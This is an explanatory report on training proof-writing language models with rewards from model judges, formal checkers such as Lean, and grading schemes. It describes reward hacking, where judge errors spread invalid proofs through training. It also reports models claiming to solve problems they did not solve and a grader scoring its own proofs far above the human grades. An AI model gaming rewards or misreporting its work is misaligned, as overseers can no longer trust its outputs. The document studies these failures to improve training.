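# Model-graded rewards for whole written proofs in training mathematical reasoning models

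## Proofs, graders and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers have taught such models mathematics largely by rewarding them when a checker finds that their final answer to a problem matches a known value. But much of mathematics calls for a proof, which has no final answer to compare, and the only way to assess a proof is to read its argument.

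Some developers have therefore had a second language model grade each complete proof, and have used the grade as the training reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for a very large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In this report, the proof writer is the model that learns to write proofs, and the judge is the model that grades them.

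### A right answer from a bad argument

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example of what answer checking misses. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g on the real numbers that takes every real value and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 first tried a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substitution gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so b is 0 and a is either 5 or −4, and only 5 makes g increase. From this, it concluded that g(x) = 5x is the only solution.

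o3 gave the only solution, but it had considered only straight lines, and the problem was about all functions. An answer checker would give this full marks, but Luong and colleagues expect that it would earn few or no points in a proof competition.

The missing part of the proof starts by setting x = 0, which gives g(g(0)) = g(0). A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so g(0) = 0. For positive x, each term of the sequence x, g(x), g(g(x)), … from the third onwards equals the previous term plus 20 times the one before that, so the nth term has the form A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ. Since g takes every real value, the sequence also extends backwards, and since g increases and fixes 0, every term in both directions is positive. If B were not 0, the B part would outweigh the A part far enough back, and its alternating sign would make some terms negative. So B = 0 and g(x) = 5x, and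 the same argument works for negative x. The straight-line argument never used the condition that g takes every real value, which hinted that something was missing.

Other problems have no answer to guess because the statement already contains the conclusion, so an answer key would be useless. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, cite the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that, given positive integers k and d, for all large enough odd n, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n exceeds d.

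### Reinforcement learning on a language model

One way to teach proof writing is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate proofs that someone else (often a stronger model) has written. Reinforcement learning needs no model proof to copy. It needs only a way to score attempts, and it runs in a loop:

1. Take a problem and sample several complete attempts, or rollouts, from the proof writer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens at random.
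2. Give each rollout a score.
3. Adjust the model's parameters slightly, so that the token sequences in the better-scoring rollouts become more probable and those in the worse-scoring ones less probable.
4. Go back to the first step with the adjusted model and new problems.

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the expected reward E[R(X, Y)], where X is a problem from the training set, Y is a proof that the model samples for X using θ, and R(X, Y) is the proof's score.

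If four rollouts on one problem score 7, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 2. An algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares rollouts on the same problem, makes the first one more likely and the other three less likely, including the one that earned a point. If all four had scored 0, none would be above or below the average, and the model would learn nothing from that problem in that round. Qu and colleagues therefore dropped problems on which no rollout succeeded.

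In the basic form of this method, the update uses only the judge's score. Even if the judge explains a mistake in detail, that explanation isn't passed to the proof writer. The update also pushes every token in a successful rollout in the same direction, whether the token belongs to the key idea or to a harmless detour. Learning this way takes many attempts. Qu and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per batch, or 1,024 attempts of up to 50,000 tokens each, which is more than human graders could keep up with.

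### What the judge does

A judge is a language model with grading instructions. Luong and colleagues published the full instructions for ProofAutoGrader, a judge they built to grade a benchmark. Judges used in training work in much the same way. The prompt contains the problem, a reference solution (a known correct proof), guidelines on what earns credit for that problem, and the proof to grade. The model's instructions are to study the reference, verify every step, assess how much real progress the proof makes and compare the findings with the guidelines. They include a warning about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a score of 7, 6, 1 or 0 in a fixed format so that a program can extract it.

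Graders vary in design. For example, Shao and colleagues trained one that evaluates proofs without a reference solution. It assigns one of three grades: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

An alternative is to score each step separately and reward the proof writer step by step, which people call a process reward. Step scores show where an argument broke, so training can penalise the bad step and leave the good ones alone. They also require someone to decide what counts as a step and to obtain a reliable label for each one. And a proof can fail without any false calculation. In the o3 example every line of algebra is true. The fault lies in the functions that the argument never considers, and a grader notices it only by comparing the whole text with the question. A whole-proof grade can register that kind of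 omission, at the price of compressing tens of thousands of tokens into one number. Qu and colleagues chose the single grade and used no process rewards. (ProofAutoGrader's instruction to check every step concerns how the judge reads; its output is still one number.)

### How a judge can be wrong

A false accept is an invalid proof that the judge grades as correct. Luong and colleagues describe one kind that their judge often misses. A model proved that x + y + z + t is at least 4 times the fourth root of xyzt, and that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least xyzt. It then concluded that 8 times the fourth root of xyzt is at least xyzt. This inference assumes that if A is at least B and A is at least C, then B is at least C, which is false. For example, ten is at least three and at least seven, but three is not at least seven. The error is easy to miss between lines of correct algebra.

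A false reject is a valid proof that the judge grades as wrong. Luong and colleagues describe a near case from geometry, in which a model took a different route from the reference solution. Its key lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma follows immediately from a standard fact, and the human grader gave the solution 6 points out of 7. ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution as wrong. On a 7-point scale, both definitions need a cut-off for "correct", and this solution would count as a false reject if the cut-off were 6 but not if it were 7.

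Such errors are only noise in ordinary grading, but they are worse in training because the loop makes whatever scores well more common. If one rollout in fifty contains the false inequality step and the judge gives it 7 points, while honest incomplete attempts get 1, the update makes the false step a little more likely. The next round contains more of it, and the grades reinforce it again. A judge that was wrong about 2% of the proofs at the start could end up wrong about most of them without having changed. This is reward hacking, in which the judge's grades rise without a matching rise in the validity of the proofs. It can happen even if the proof writer has no intention to deceive.

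False rejects do damage that is harder to notice. If the judge gives a valid but unusual proof a score of 0, the model becomes less likely to write that proof again, so training can drift towards the kinds of argument the judge recognises.

### Is checking easier than finding?

Training on model-graded proofs assumes that a model can recognise a good proof more easily than it can write one. This difference is usually called the generation-verification gap, and there are reasons to expect it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the psychology of memory, which distinguishes recalling something from recognising it, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer is no.

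The Hamiltonian cycle problem is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses it as a test task. The problem gives a set of points, with some pairs joined by lines, and asks for a round trip along the lines that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 points means looking up 20 lines, while finding one by brute force could mean trying about 6 × 10¹⁶ orderings. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can also find a solution by proposing candidates and testing them one by one, so the gap between checking and finding is the amount of searching required.

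This only partly carries over to written proofs. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that finding an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, and can even become easier than checking one. In its example, anyone can produce two graphs (points joined by lines) that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of lines, but confirming that two arbitrary graphs differ can take far more work. Written proofs are also hard to check because authors skip steps they consider routine, and a reader who wants to be sure has to redo some of the finding to fill them in. Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid this by making the author spell out every step in a programming language. A judge of ordinary prose has no exact test, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that with approximate judges in general, choosing outputs by their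 grades raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a correct output.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested for the gap directly on difficult mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct labels. On all but a few problems, the share of steps that a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the bar is lower than it sounds, because a model that marks every step as correct already matches the share it wrote correctly. To beat that share, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Shao and colleagues are less optimistic about whole proofs. They observe that models trained on final answers often call a proof valid when it contains obvious flaws, and they name the lack of a gap as an obstacle to further progress.

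A little arithmetic shows why the reward needs the gap. Let p be the fraction of rollouts that are valid, t the chance that the judge accepts a valid proof, and f the chance that it accepts an invalid one. Then the fraction of accepted proofs that are really valid is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t equals f, this reduces to p, and the grade carries no information. With a seemingly good judge, say t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 (invented numbers), 90% of the accepted proofs are valid on a problem where half the rollouts are valid. That share falls to about 32% on a harder problem where 5% of rollouts are valid, and to about 8% where 1% are valid. The judge is therefore much less useful on the problems where the proof writer has most to learn, because most of the rewards there go to invalid proofs. The value of f can also change during training. As the proof writer improves, its remaining errors may become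 subtler and harder to catch, which is why Shao and colleagues treat the gap as something they have to maintain throughout training.

### Olympiad scores and the benchmarks

Most of this work uses problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world championship for secondary-school students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants have four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two consecutive days. They receive a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each problem, for a maximum total of 42. According to the IMO's summary, about half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so "gold level" means roughly the top twelfth.

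Each problem has a marking scheme, which a jury of national team leaders approves before the contest. The leaders and a group of coordinators from the host organisation read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on the scores. In Chen (2020), in *Remarks on English*, an olympiad coach puts the unwritten meaning of the scores into plain words:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | The problem is solved |
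| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the central idea |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant, non-trivial progress |
| 0 | Busy work, special cases, a lot of writing |

Scores of 3 and 4 are absent from this list and rare in practice. Chen (2025) explains in *Guidance for problem captains* that graders first decide whether a contestant has essentially solved the problem (5 to 7 points) or has not (0 to 2). Partial scores need not add up, so each half of a two-part problem may be worth 2 points alone, while both together earn 7. One of his sample schemes lists "0 points for the correct answer". In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a coordinator recalls that most scripts on the fifth problem of 2024 scored 0, 1 or 7. A proof-writing model that improves from 0 to 2 points on such a scale has made progress but still has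 not solved the problem.

Three collections of problems recur in the evidence:

| Benchmark | Contents | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 problems, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory | The correct final answer |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced | A complete proof, on a scale of 0 to 7 |
| ProofBench | 145 problems from six competitions held in 2022–2025, with 435 model-written proofs that experts have graded | Originally, agreement with the experts' grades; later also the quality of new proofs |

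Luong and colleagues made IMO-AnswerBench and IMO-ProofBench. For IMO-AnswerBench, they reworded or altered past competition problems so that a model could not just reproduce a memorised solution, and they rewrote yes-or-no questions because these are too easy to guess. In the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, 18 problems are new, 6 are altered versions of IMO 2024 problems, and 6 come directly from USAMO 2025.

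Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a separate project despite the similar name, to test graders. They collected proofs from three models and had people with competition experience score them from 0 to 7. Some of the problems come from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition where each problem is worth 10 points, so they converted those scores to the 7-point scale. Qu and colleagues later used the same problems to test proof writers.

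A percentage on either proof benchmark usually means the share of available points, which can differ from the share of problems solved. Luong and colleagues relied on human experts for their main IMO-ProofBench scores, while Qu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so two published scores can differ because of the graders as well as the proofs.

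## Choosing between answer checks, formal checkers and model grades

Before training a model to write proofs, a developer must choose a source of reward. The main options differ in what a full score guarantees, how much they cost and which problems they can handle.

| Source of reward | What a full score certifies | Main cost | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | The answer matches a known value | Almost nothing per attempt | Problems that ask only for a proof, and bad arguments with right answers |
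| Proof assistant such as Lean | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | Translating the problems, then long searches | Proofs in prose, and problems that its library cannot yet express |
| Human grading | An expert found the argument convincing | Hours of expert time | Training runs with thousands of attempts |
| A model's grade | A judge found the argument convincing | A model has to read every attempt | No type of problem is out of reach, but the judge's mistakes become part of the reward |

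### What answer-trained models wrote

Answer checks made models very good at contests that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether that skill carried over to proofs. They gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of USAMO 2025 and asked each model for four full proofs per problem. Four graders marked the 264 proofs, two to each proof. All four had experience with national IMO teams or the final selection for them.

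Seven of the eleven models earned less than 5% of the available points. Those seven made 168 attempts, and only one, by xAI's Grok 3 on the first problem, earned the full 7 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42. The highest score was 12.6, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months after the contest. The better models earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems.

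The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The models' most common errors were logical, and o3-mini often called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. This can succeed when a checker tests only the final number, because such patterns often do continue.

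Developers who train models on final answers usually tell the model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it. Petrov and colleagues found that many models boxed something even when the problem had no answer to box, and traced this directly to the reward. The fifth problem asked for all positive integers k that make a certain sum an integer for every n. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even k has this property, but its reasoning then led it to box only the number 2.

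The boxed answers are good evidence that answer rewards affected how the models write. The low scores are weaker evidence against those rewards, because Petrov and colleagues compared finished products from several companies rather than versions of one model trained with different rewards. They also suggested that GRPO may be insufficient for detailed logic, but GRPO only compares scores, and it works the same way whether those come from an answer key or a judge of proofs.

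The earlier scores are now out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the team that runs the MathArena evaluation site, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98% on USAMO 2026 and the best open model in its comparison, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 61%. In the same report, the best model from before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on that contest, a figure that leaves out the roughly 25% Petrov and colleagues recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase is very large from either starting point, but contest scores alone cannot show which reward produced it.

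### Human and model graders

Human grading is the standard for judging the other rewards, but it is too slow for training. Each grader in the USAMO study read 132 proofs, and a single training batch for QED-Nano contained nearly four times as many proofs as the entire study.

Petrov and colleagues tested models as graders, giving each one the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 gave most models similarly inflated scores. o4-mini came closer to the human scores, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models, giving them about 41% more points relative to the human baseline.

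The MathArena team got much better results a year later, when it had three models grade the USAMO 2026 proofs and then had people review every solution. On the proofs of three leading models, GPT-5.4's grades were within one percentage point of the final scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less reliable, giving Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66% against a final score of 47%. Because the reviewers started from existing grades, the agreement is probably a little higher than fully independent grading would have produced. Even so, model grades were a poor substitute for human ones in 2025, and by 2026 the choice of which model to use as a grader mattered more than whether to use one at all.

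### Formal proofs and AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language in which both a theorem and its proof are code, so a program can check the proof without a grader having to be convinced. The user starts with a goal and applies tactics, which are commands that replace the goal with simpler ones. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. When no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof. If the proof passes, it is correct, assuming the kernel has no bugs.

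*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. The system is randomly assigned to prove or disprove a statement, and the network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified.

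The main test used 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, that experts had written in Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved 33% of them with two minutes of computing per problem on one TPU (Google's AI chip), and 58% with 500 TPU-days per problem. Most of the extra computing went on further training on variants of each problem it had to solve, so the 33% is a better guide to what it had learned from the main training. At the 2024 IMO, it proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days.

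Such training needs far more Lean problems than people have written, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced several versions of each, about 80 million statements in total. The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

### What goes wrong in translation

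Experts checked the translator's first attempts on 50 IMO problems and found 60% correct overall, with 81% correct in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. These errors hardly mattered for AlphaProof's training, because a bad translation is a different problem that the system can still learn from by proving or disproving it.

Accurate translation into Lean matters a great deal when someone wants the original problem solved. For the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the Lean statements themselves, and they were unable to formalize one combinatorics problem throughout the first day. The automatic translator succeeded on the three problems that AlphaProof went on to prove. The team had to use a separate system for the geometry problem because Lean's library lacked basic notions needed to state many geometry problems.

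Translating a statement into Lean can change its meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The identity a − b + b = a therefore becomes false if a translator simply declares a and b as natural numbers. For a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 5. An error can also make a theorem too easy. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them and the proof is worthless. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a standard collection of contest problems in Lean, and had to correct it before testing on it.

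A developer who wants proofs in prose might translate each one into Lean and reward those that pass. The translator has to supply every routine step that the prose left out. If the translation doesn't pass, the fault could lie in the proof, the translator or the Lean library, so a valid proof may score zero. Petrov and colleagues make a similar complaint about formal benchmarks, where a minor error can make a mostly correct proof fail.

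The translator can also fill gaps in the proof it is translating. For example, o3's solution to the functional equation considered only straight lines. If the translator added the missing argument about sequences and Lean accepted the code, o3's original text would earn full marks for an argument it does not contain.

Even a proof written directly in Lean needs a check that it proves the intended statement by legitimate means. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry". Hubert and colleagues rejected any step that used it, and finally checked that each proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The MathArena team uses a tool that stops models from changing a statement's meaning with tricks of Lean syntax.

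### Rewarding single tactics

Lean-based training usually bases rewards only on whether a proof passes or fails, though some developers also use the error messages, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) assigned a reward to every tactic. This avoids the usual difficulty of defining steps and labeling the faulty ones for process rewards, because Lean does both automatically.

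In a valid proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, while the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun then subtract the share of attempts on that problem that succeeded. If a quarter succeeded, the sound tactics in a failed proof end up at −0.30 and the others at −0.35, so the sound tactics are still penalized, only slightly less. They add this number to the usual whole-proof reward, but only on the first token of each tactic, which normally names the tactic and so determines what kind of step comes next.

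They tested this on models with 7 billion parameters. With 64 attempts per problem, their method raised one model's score on miniF2F by a modest 2.5 percentage points, against 1.2 points for the whole-proof reward alone. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, the same model's score at 64 attempts stayed at about 19%. Tactic rewards alone did worse on miniF2F, which makes sense because a tactic can be sound without helping to complete the proof.

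The time limit for checking also affected what the model learned. With five seconds per proof, too many valid proofs timed out and training suffered. Fifteen seconds gave the best overall results, and sometimes beat thirty. Kim and Yun suspect that the fifteen-second limit pushed the model towards concise proofs.

### Between prose and formal proof

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, apply formal checks to logic puzzles in ordinary language. In their method, PROOF-R1, the model writes its argument in steps, stating the facts it uses, the rule of logic and the conclusion for each. A solver then searches for a case in which the facts are true and the conclusion is false. For example, if all managers have access to a system and Alex is not a manager, the model might conclude that Alex lacks access. Alex could have access for another reason, so the solver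 finds a counterexample and the step fails. Any later step that relies on it also fails.

PROOF-R1 gives 0 to a badly formatted step and 0.1 to a readable step whose conclusion does not follow. If the conclusion follows but the rule is wrong or the step makes no real progress, the step earns 0.3. A step that passes every check earns 1. PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on, and only those steps share in the reward for a correct answer.

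Zhang and colleagues report better answer accuracy on three benchmarks with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, their puzzles state the premises in formal logic as well as in words, and the answer comes from a short list. Olympiad problems usually have neither formal premises nor a list of possible answers. Systems such as Safe and VeriCoT, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, translate a model's own steps into Lean or formal logic, but they then face the translation problem at every step.

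DeepTheorem (2025) uses no formal language. It rewrites theorems as questions that the model must either prove or disprove, and the reward depends on whether the model picks the right side. For example, the claim that the product of three consecutive integers is always divisible by 6 is true, but it becomes false if 6 is replaced with 12, since 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. This turns a proof problem into an answer check, so a model can earn the reward without a valid proof. Random guessing succeeds half the time. Requiring the right verdict on three versions of a theorem would cut that chance to one in eight, but a model could still do well by testing a few small cases.

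Questions of this kind do address a real fault, though. The MathArena team altered claims from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16%. A proof-writing model trained only on true statements never gets a reward for objecting to the question.

Another option is to reward reasoning that makes a reference proof more likely. A language model can compute the probability of an existing text. Let x be the problem, z the model's reasoning and y* the reference proof. The reward is log p(y* | x, z), or this value divided by the length of the proof. This method requires no judge or formal language.

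Scoring reasoning by how well it predicts a reference answer is close to an ordinary answer check when the answer is one word. With a two-page proof, the score measures something rather different from validity, because much of it depends on the wording of routine sentences. Reasoning that leads to a valid proof by induction may also score badly if the reference proof counts objects instead. The method is useless for unsolved problems, which have no reference proof to predict.

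### Which reward suits which problem

The case for formal checking is strongest on hard problems, where valid proofs can be so rare that most of the proofs a model judge accepts are wrong. If the formal statement is faithful and Lean's kernel is sound, Lean accepts only valid proofs, however rare they are. Lean also needs no reference solution or grading scheme, so a model can train on open problems. Translating a statement into Lean takes a lot of work, but the developer does it only once and can use the result in every later training run.

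These advantages are decisive if the goal is to find out whether a theorem is true and Lean's library covers the subject. They shrink if a developer replaces Lean with a model that predicts its verdict, since that model can be wrong. Lean is also not yet practical for every problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 proved 17% of a set of research-level statements in Lean and correctly answered 74% of a separate set of research questions with checkable final answers. The sets contain different problems, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Some of the Lean problems could require thousands of lines of code, and the MathArena team expects scores to rise as models and Lean improve. Systems built to write such proofs can cost over $50 per problem, according to the same report.

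Answer checks still make sense when a problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess and the developer cares mainly about whether the answer is correct. They can also screen proofs with little compute, because a proof that ends in the wrong answer needs no further reading. Human graders are best reserved for testing the automatic graders.

A model's grade makes most sense when people will read the proofs, the problems have no final answer to compare, and translation into a formal language is unreliable. Olympiad combinatorics is a good example. AlphaProof's translator translated only a third of those problems correctly, and even when experts translated them, AlphaProof proved only 20%.

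## Writing the grading scheme

The judge's prompt always includes the problem and the proof to grade. The developer can add a scale, a reference solution, a grading scheme for that problem, and instructions for applying the scheme. *MathArena* (2025) notes that competitions rarely publish their schemes, so the experts who grade proofs for that site write their own. That is feasible for six problems but not for five thousand, so developers who train on large collections have a model write the schemes. Developers can also leave the scheme out, but Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues warned in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that partial credit is subjective and inconsistent without a clear one.

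### Scales

Shao and colleagues grade every problem under one general scheme, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle grade is for small flaws, not partial progress, so an attempt that stops halfway scores 0. Both Ma and colleagues and Qu and colleagues use the olympiad scale of 0 to 7, with a separate scheme for each problem. Under these schemes, an unfinished attempt can earn a point or two for a useful lemma. In *MaxProof*, which describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs, the judge returns any number from 0 to 1.

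Grading is less precise than the finer scales suggest. Even with a shared scheme, when two of Ma and colleagues' experts graded the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave their human graders only four grades because they expected a scale of 0 to 7 to take much more work and produce less consistent scores.

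### What partial credit adds and what it risks

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are valid. With 16 rollouts and a pass-or-fail grade, all of them fail about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), and GRPO then has no signal to train on because the rewards are identical. If the grade also counts partial progress, the rollouts' grades will usually differ, and the model can learn from the problem. MiniMax gives this as the advantage of its continuous score.

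According to MiniMax, the drawback of a continuous score is that it amplifies the judge's noise. If four attempts score 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49, the training algorithm treats the first as the best, although the difference may be chance. MiniMax therefore discards all the attempts at a problem when their scores vary too little.

Judges also grade least accurately in the middle of the scale. Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference solution or a problem-specific scheme. It separated good proofs (5 points or more) from the rest quite well, but gave too many points to weak and partly correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues removed most of the zero-scoring proofs from a set of MathArena proofs. On the remaining proofs, Gemini's average error was 2.3 points, and only 32% of its grades were within a point of the human grade. Giving every proof the most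 common grade would have put 56% within a point.

Mahdavi and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Judging how far an unfinished argument has progressed requires knowing what remains to be done along that route, and being able to solve the problem another way doesn't help. So partial credit adds most of its extra signal on hard problems, where the judge is least able to assign it.

A grading scheme can also give points for the wrong things. If 15 rollouts score 0 and one scores 1 for stating a lemma it never proves, training makes the unproved lemma more common. Experts who reviewed model-written schemes for Ma and colleagues found many that gave credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, and called this the most significant problem to fix.

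### Schemes written by a model

Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a scheme for each of their roughly 5,000 training problems. They adopted a format from Ma and colleagues, who had based it on Chen's advice to olympiad graders. Each scheme has three parts:

- Checkpoints, which are steps that earn points, adding up to 7.
- Zero-credit items, which are things that students often write but that earn nothing.
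- Deductions, which either subtract a point or two or cap the total.

One of their published schemes grades proofs that a certain sequence eventually repeats. The sequence starts at 1, and each later term equals the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number c. A bound on the number of divisors earns 1 point, a proof that the sequence stays bounded earns 4, and deducing periodicity from that earns 2. Saying that the sequence is periodic because it is bounded, without proving that it is bounded, earns nothing. The scheme gives the first point for either stating the bound or proving it, which is the weakness the experts complained about.

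Another scheme, for a problem about counting pairs of grid paths that do not cross, gives 1 point for calculating the total number of pairs, 4,900. But it also lists that calculation as worth zero points if the student makes no progress on the crossing pairs. A careful judge can reconcile the two rules by awarding the point only if the student makes that further progress, but a less careful judge might award it in one rollout and withhold it in the next, and this inconsistency would directly affect the reward.

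Ma and colleagues' prompt for generating schemes includes rules to prevent some common faults. At least 4 of the 7 points must go to the main idea, and no more than 3 to routine work. The judge may apply only the largest deduction, so penalties don't add up. If the problem has several known solutions, each gets its own list of checkpoints, and a proof earns the highest total from any one list.

Two experts rated 36 schemes from a late version of this process on a scale of 0 to 3, where 2 meant mostly correct and 3 meant as good as an expert's. Both gave 35 of them a 2 or a 3. Adding examples of real olympiad schemes to the prompt made the results slightly worse. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and of high quality.

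### A worked example

A classic problem short enough to grade in full is to prove that among any n + 1 different numbers chosen from 1, 2, …, 2n, one divides another.

The reference solution writes each number as a power of 2 times an odd number (for example, 12 = 4 × 3). The odd part must be one of 1, 3, 5, …, 2n − 1, so there are n possibilities. Since n + 1 numbers are chosen, two of them must have the same odd part. The larger of these is the smaller times a power of 2, so the smaller divides the larger.

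A scheme in the three-part format could award 3 points for sorting the numbers by odd part, 2 for showing that two chosen numbers must share an odd part, and 2 for concluding that one of them divides the other. Checking small values of n would earn no points. The scheme would deduct 1 point for an easily repaired slip, such as forgetting that a chosen number may already be odd.

**Proof A** follows the reference solution in different words.

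**Proof B** reads: "Write each chosen number as a power of 2 times an odd number. Two of the chosen numbers have the same odd part. They differ only by a power of 2, so the smaller divides the larger."

**Proof C** uses induction. For n = 1, the chosen numbers are 1 and 2, and 1 divides 2. For larger n, assume that the result holds for n − 1.

- If 2n − 1 and 2n are not both among the chosen numbers, at least n of the chosen numbers are no larger than 2n − 2, and the assumption provides the pair.
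- If both are there and so is n, then n divides 2n.
- If both are there but n is not, drop 2n − 1 and replace 2n with n. This leaves n different numbers, none larger than 2n − 2, so by the assumption one divides another. If n isn't part of that pair, both numbers were among the original choices. If n is part of it, n must be the larger number, because its next multiple is 2n, which is too big. The smaller number then divides n, so it also divides 2n, which was one of the original choices.

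| Checkpoint | Points | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C, by the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the numbers by odd part | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shows that two chosen numbers share an odd part | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows that the smaller of these divides the larger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Proof B never counts the odd parts, so it never uses the fact that there are n + 1 numbers. The same text would "prove" the result for n numbers, where it is false. For example, with n = 3, none of 4, 5 and 6 divides another. Five points is a defensible score because the missing count takes one line. On the scale that Shao and colleagues use, the judge would have to decide whether this is an omitted detail (0.5) or a critical gap (0).

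Proof C is complete and deserves 7 points. If a judge applies the scheme literally and gives it 0, the average of the three scores is 4, so GRPO makes the flawed Proof B more likely and the valid Proof C less likely. If the judge gives Proof C 7 points, the average rises to 6.3 and Proof B becomes less likely. Misjudging one proof therefore changes how training affects the other proofs of the same problem.

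### How much a scheme helps

Ma and colleagues built ProofGrader, a judge for whole proofs, by comparing many designs on the 435 proofs of 145 problems in ProofBench. Three experts had scored these proofs using model-written schemes. They were told to treat a scheme as a guide to the expected solution rather than a rigid checklist, and to give full credit for valid alternatives. For 41% of the proofs, at least two experts gave scores, and they discussed any that were more than a point apart.

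Six models then graded the proofs with different materials in the prompt. The table shows each model's mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its score and the experts'.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
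| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every model, and by much more than a reference solution did. With a scheme, every model except GPT-4o had a smaller error than o3 had without any materials. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the materials given to the judge, which seems too strong given these results.

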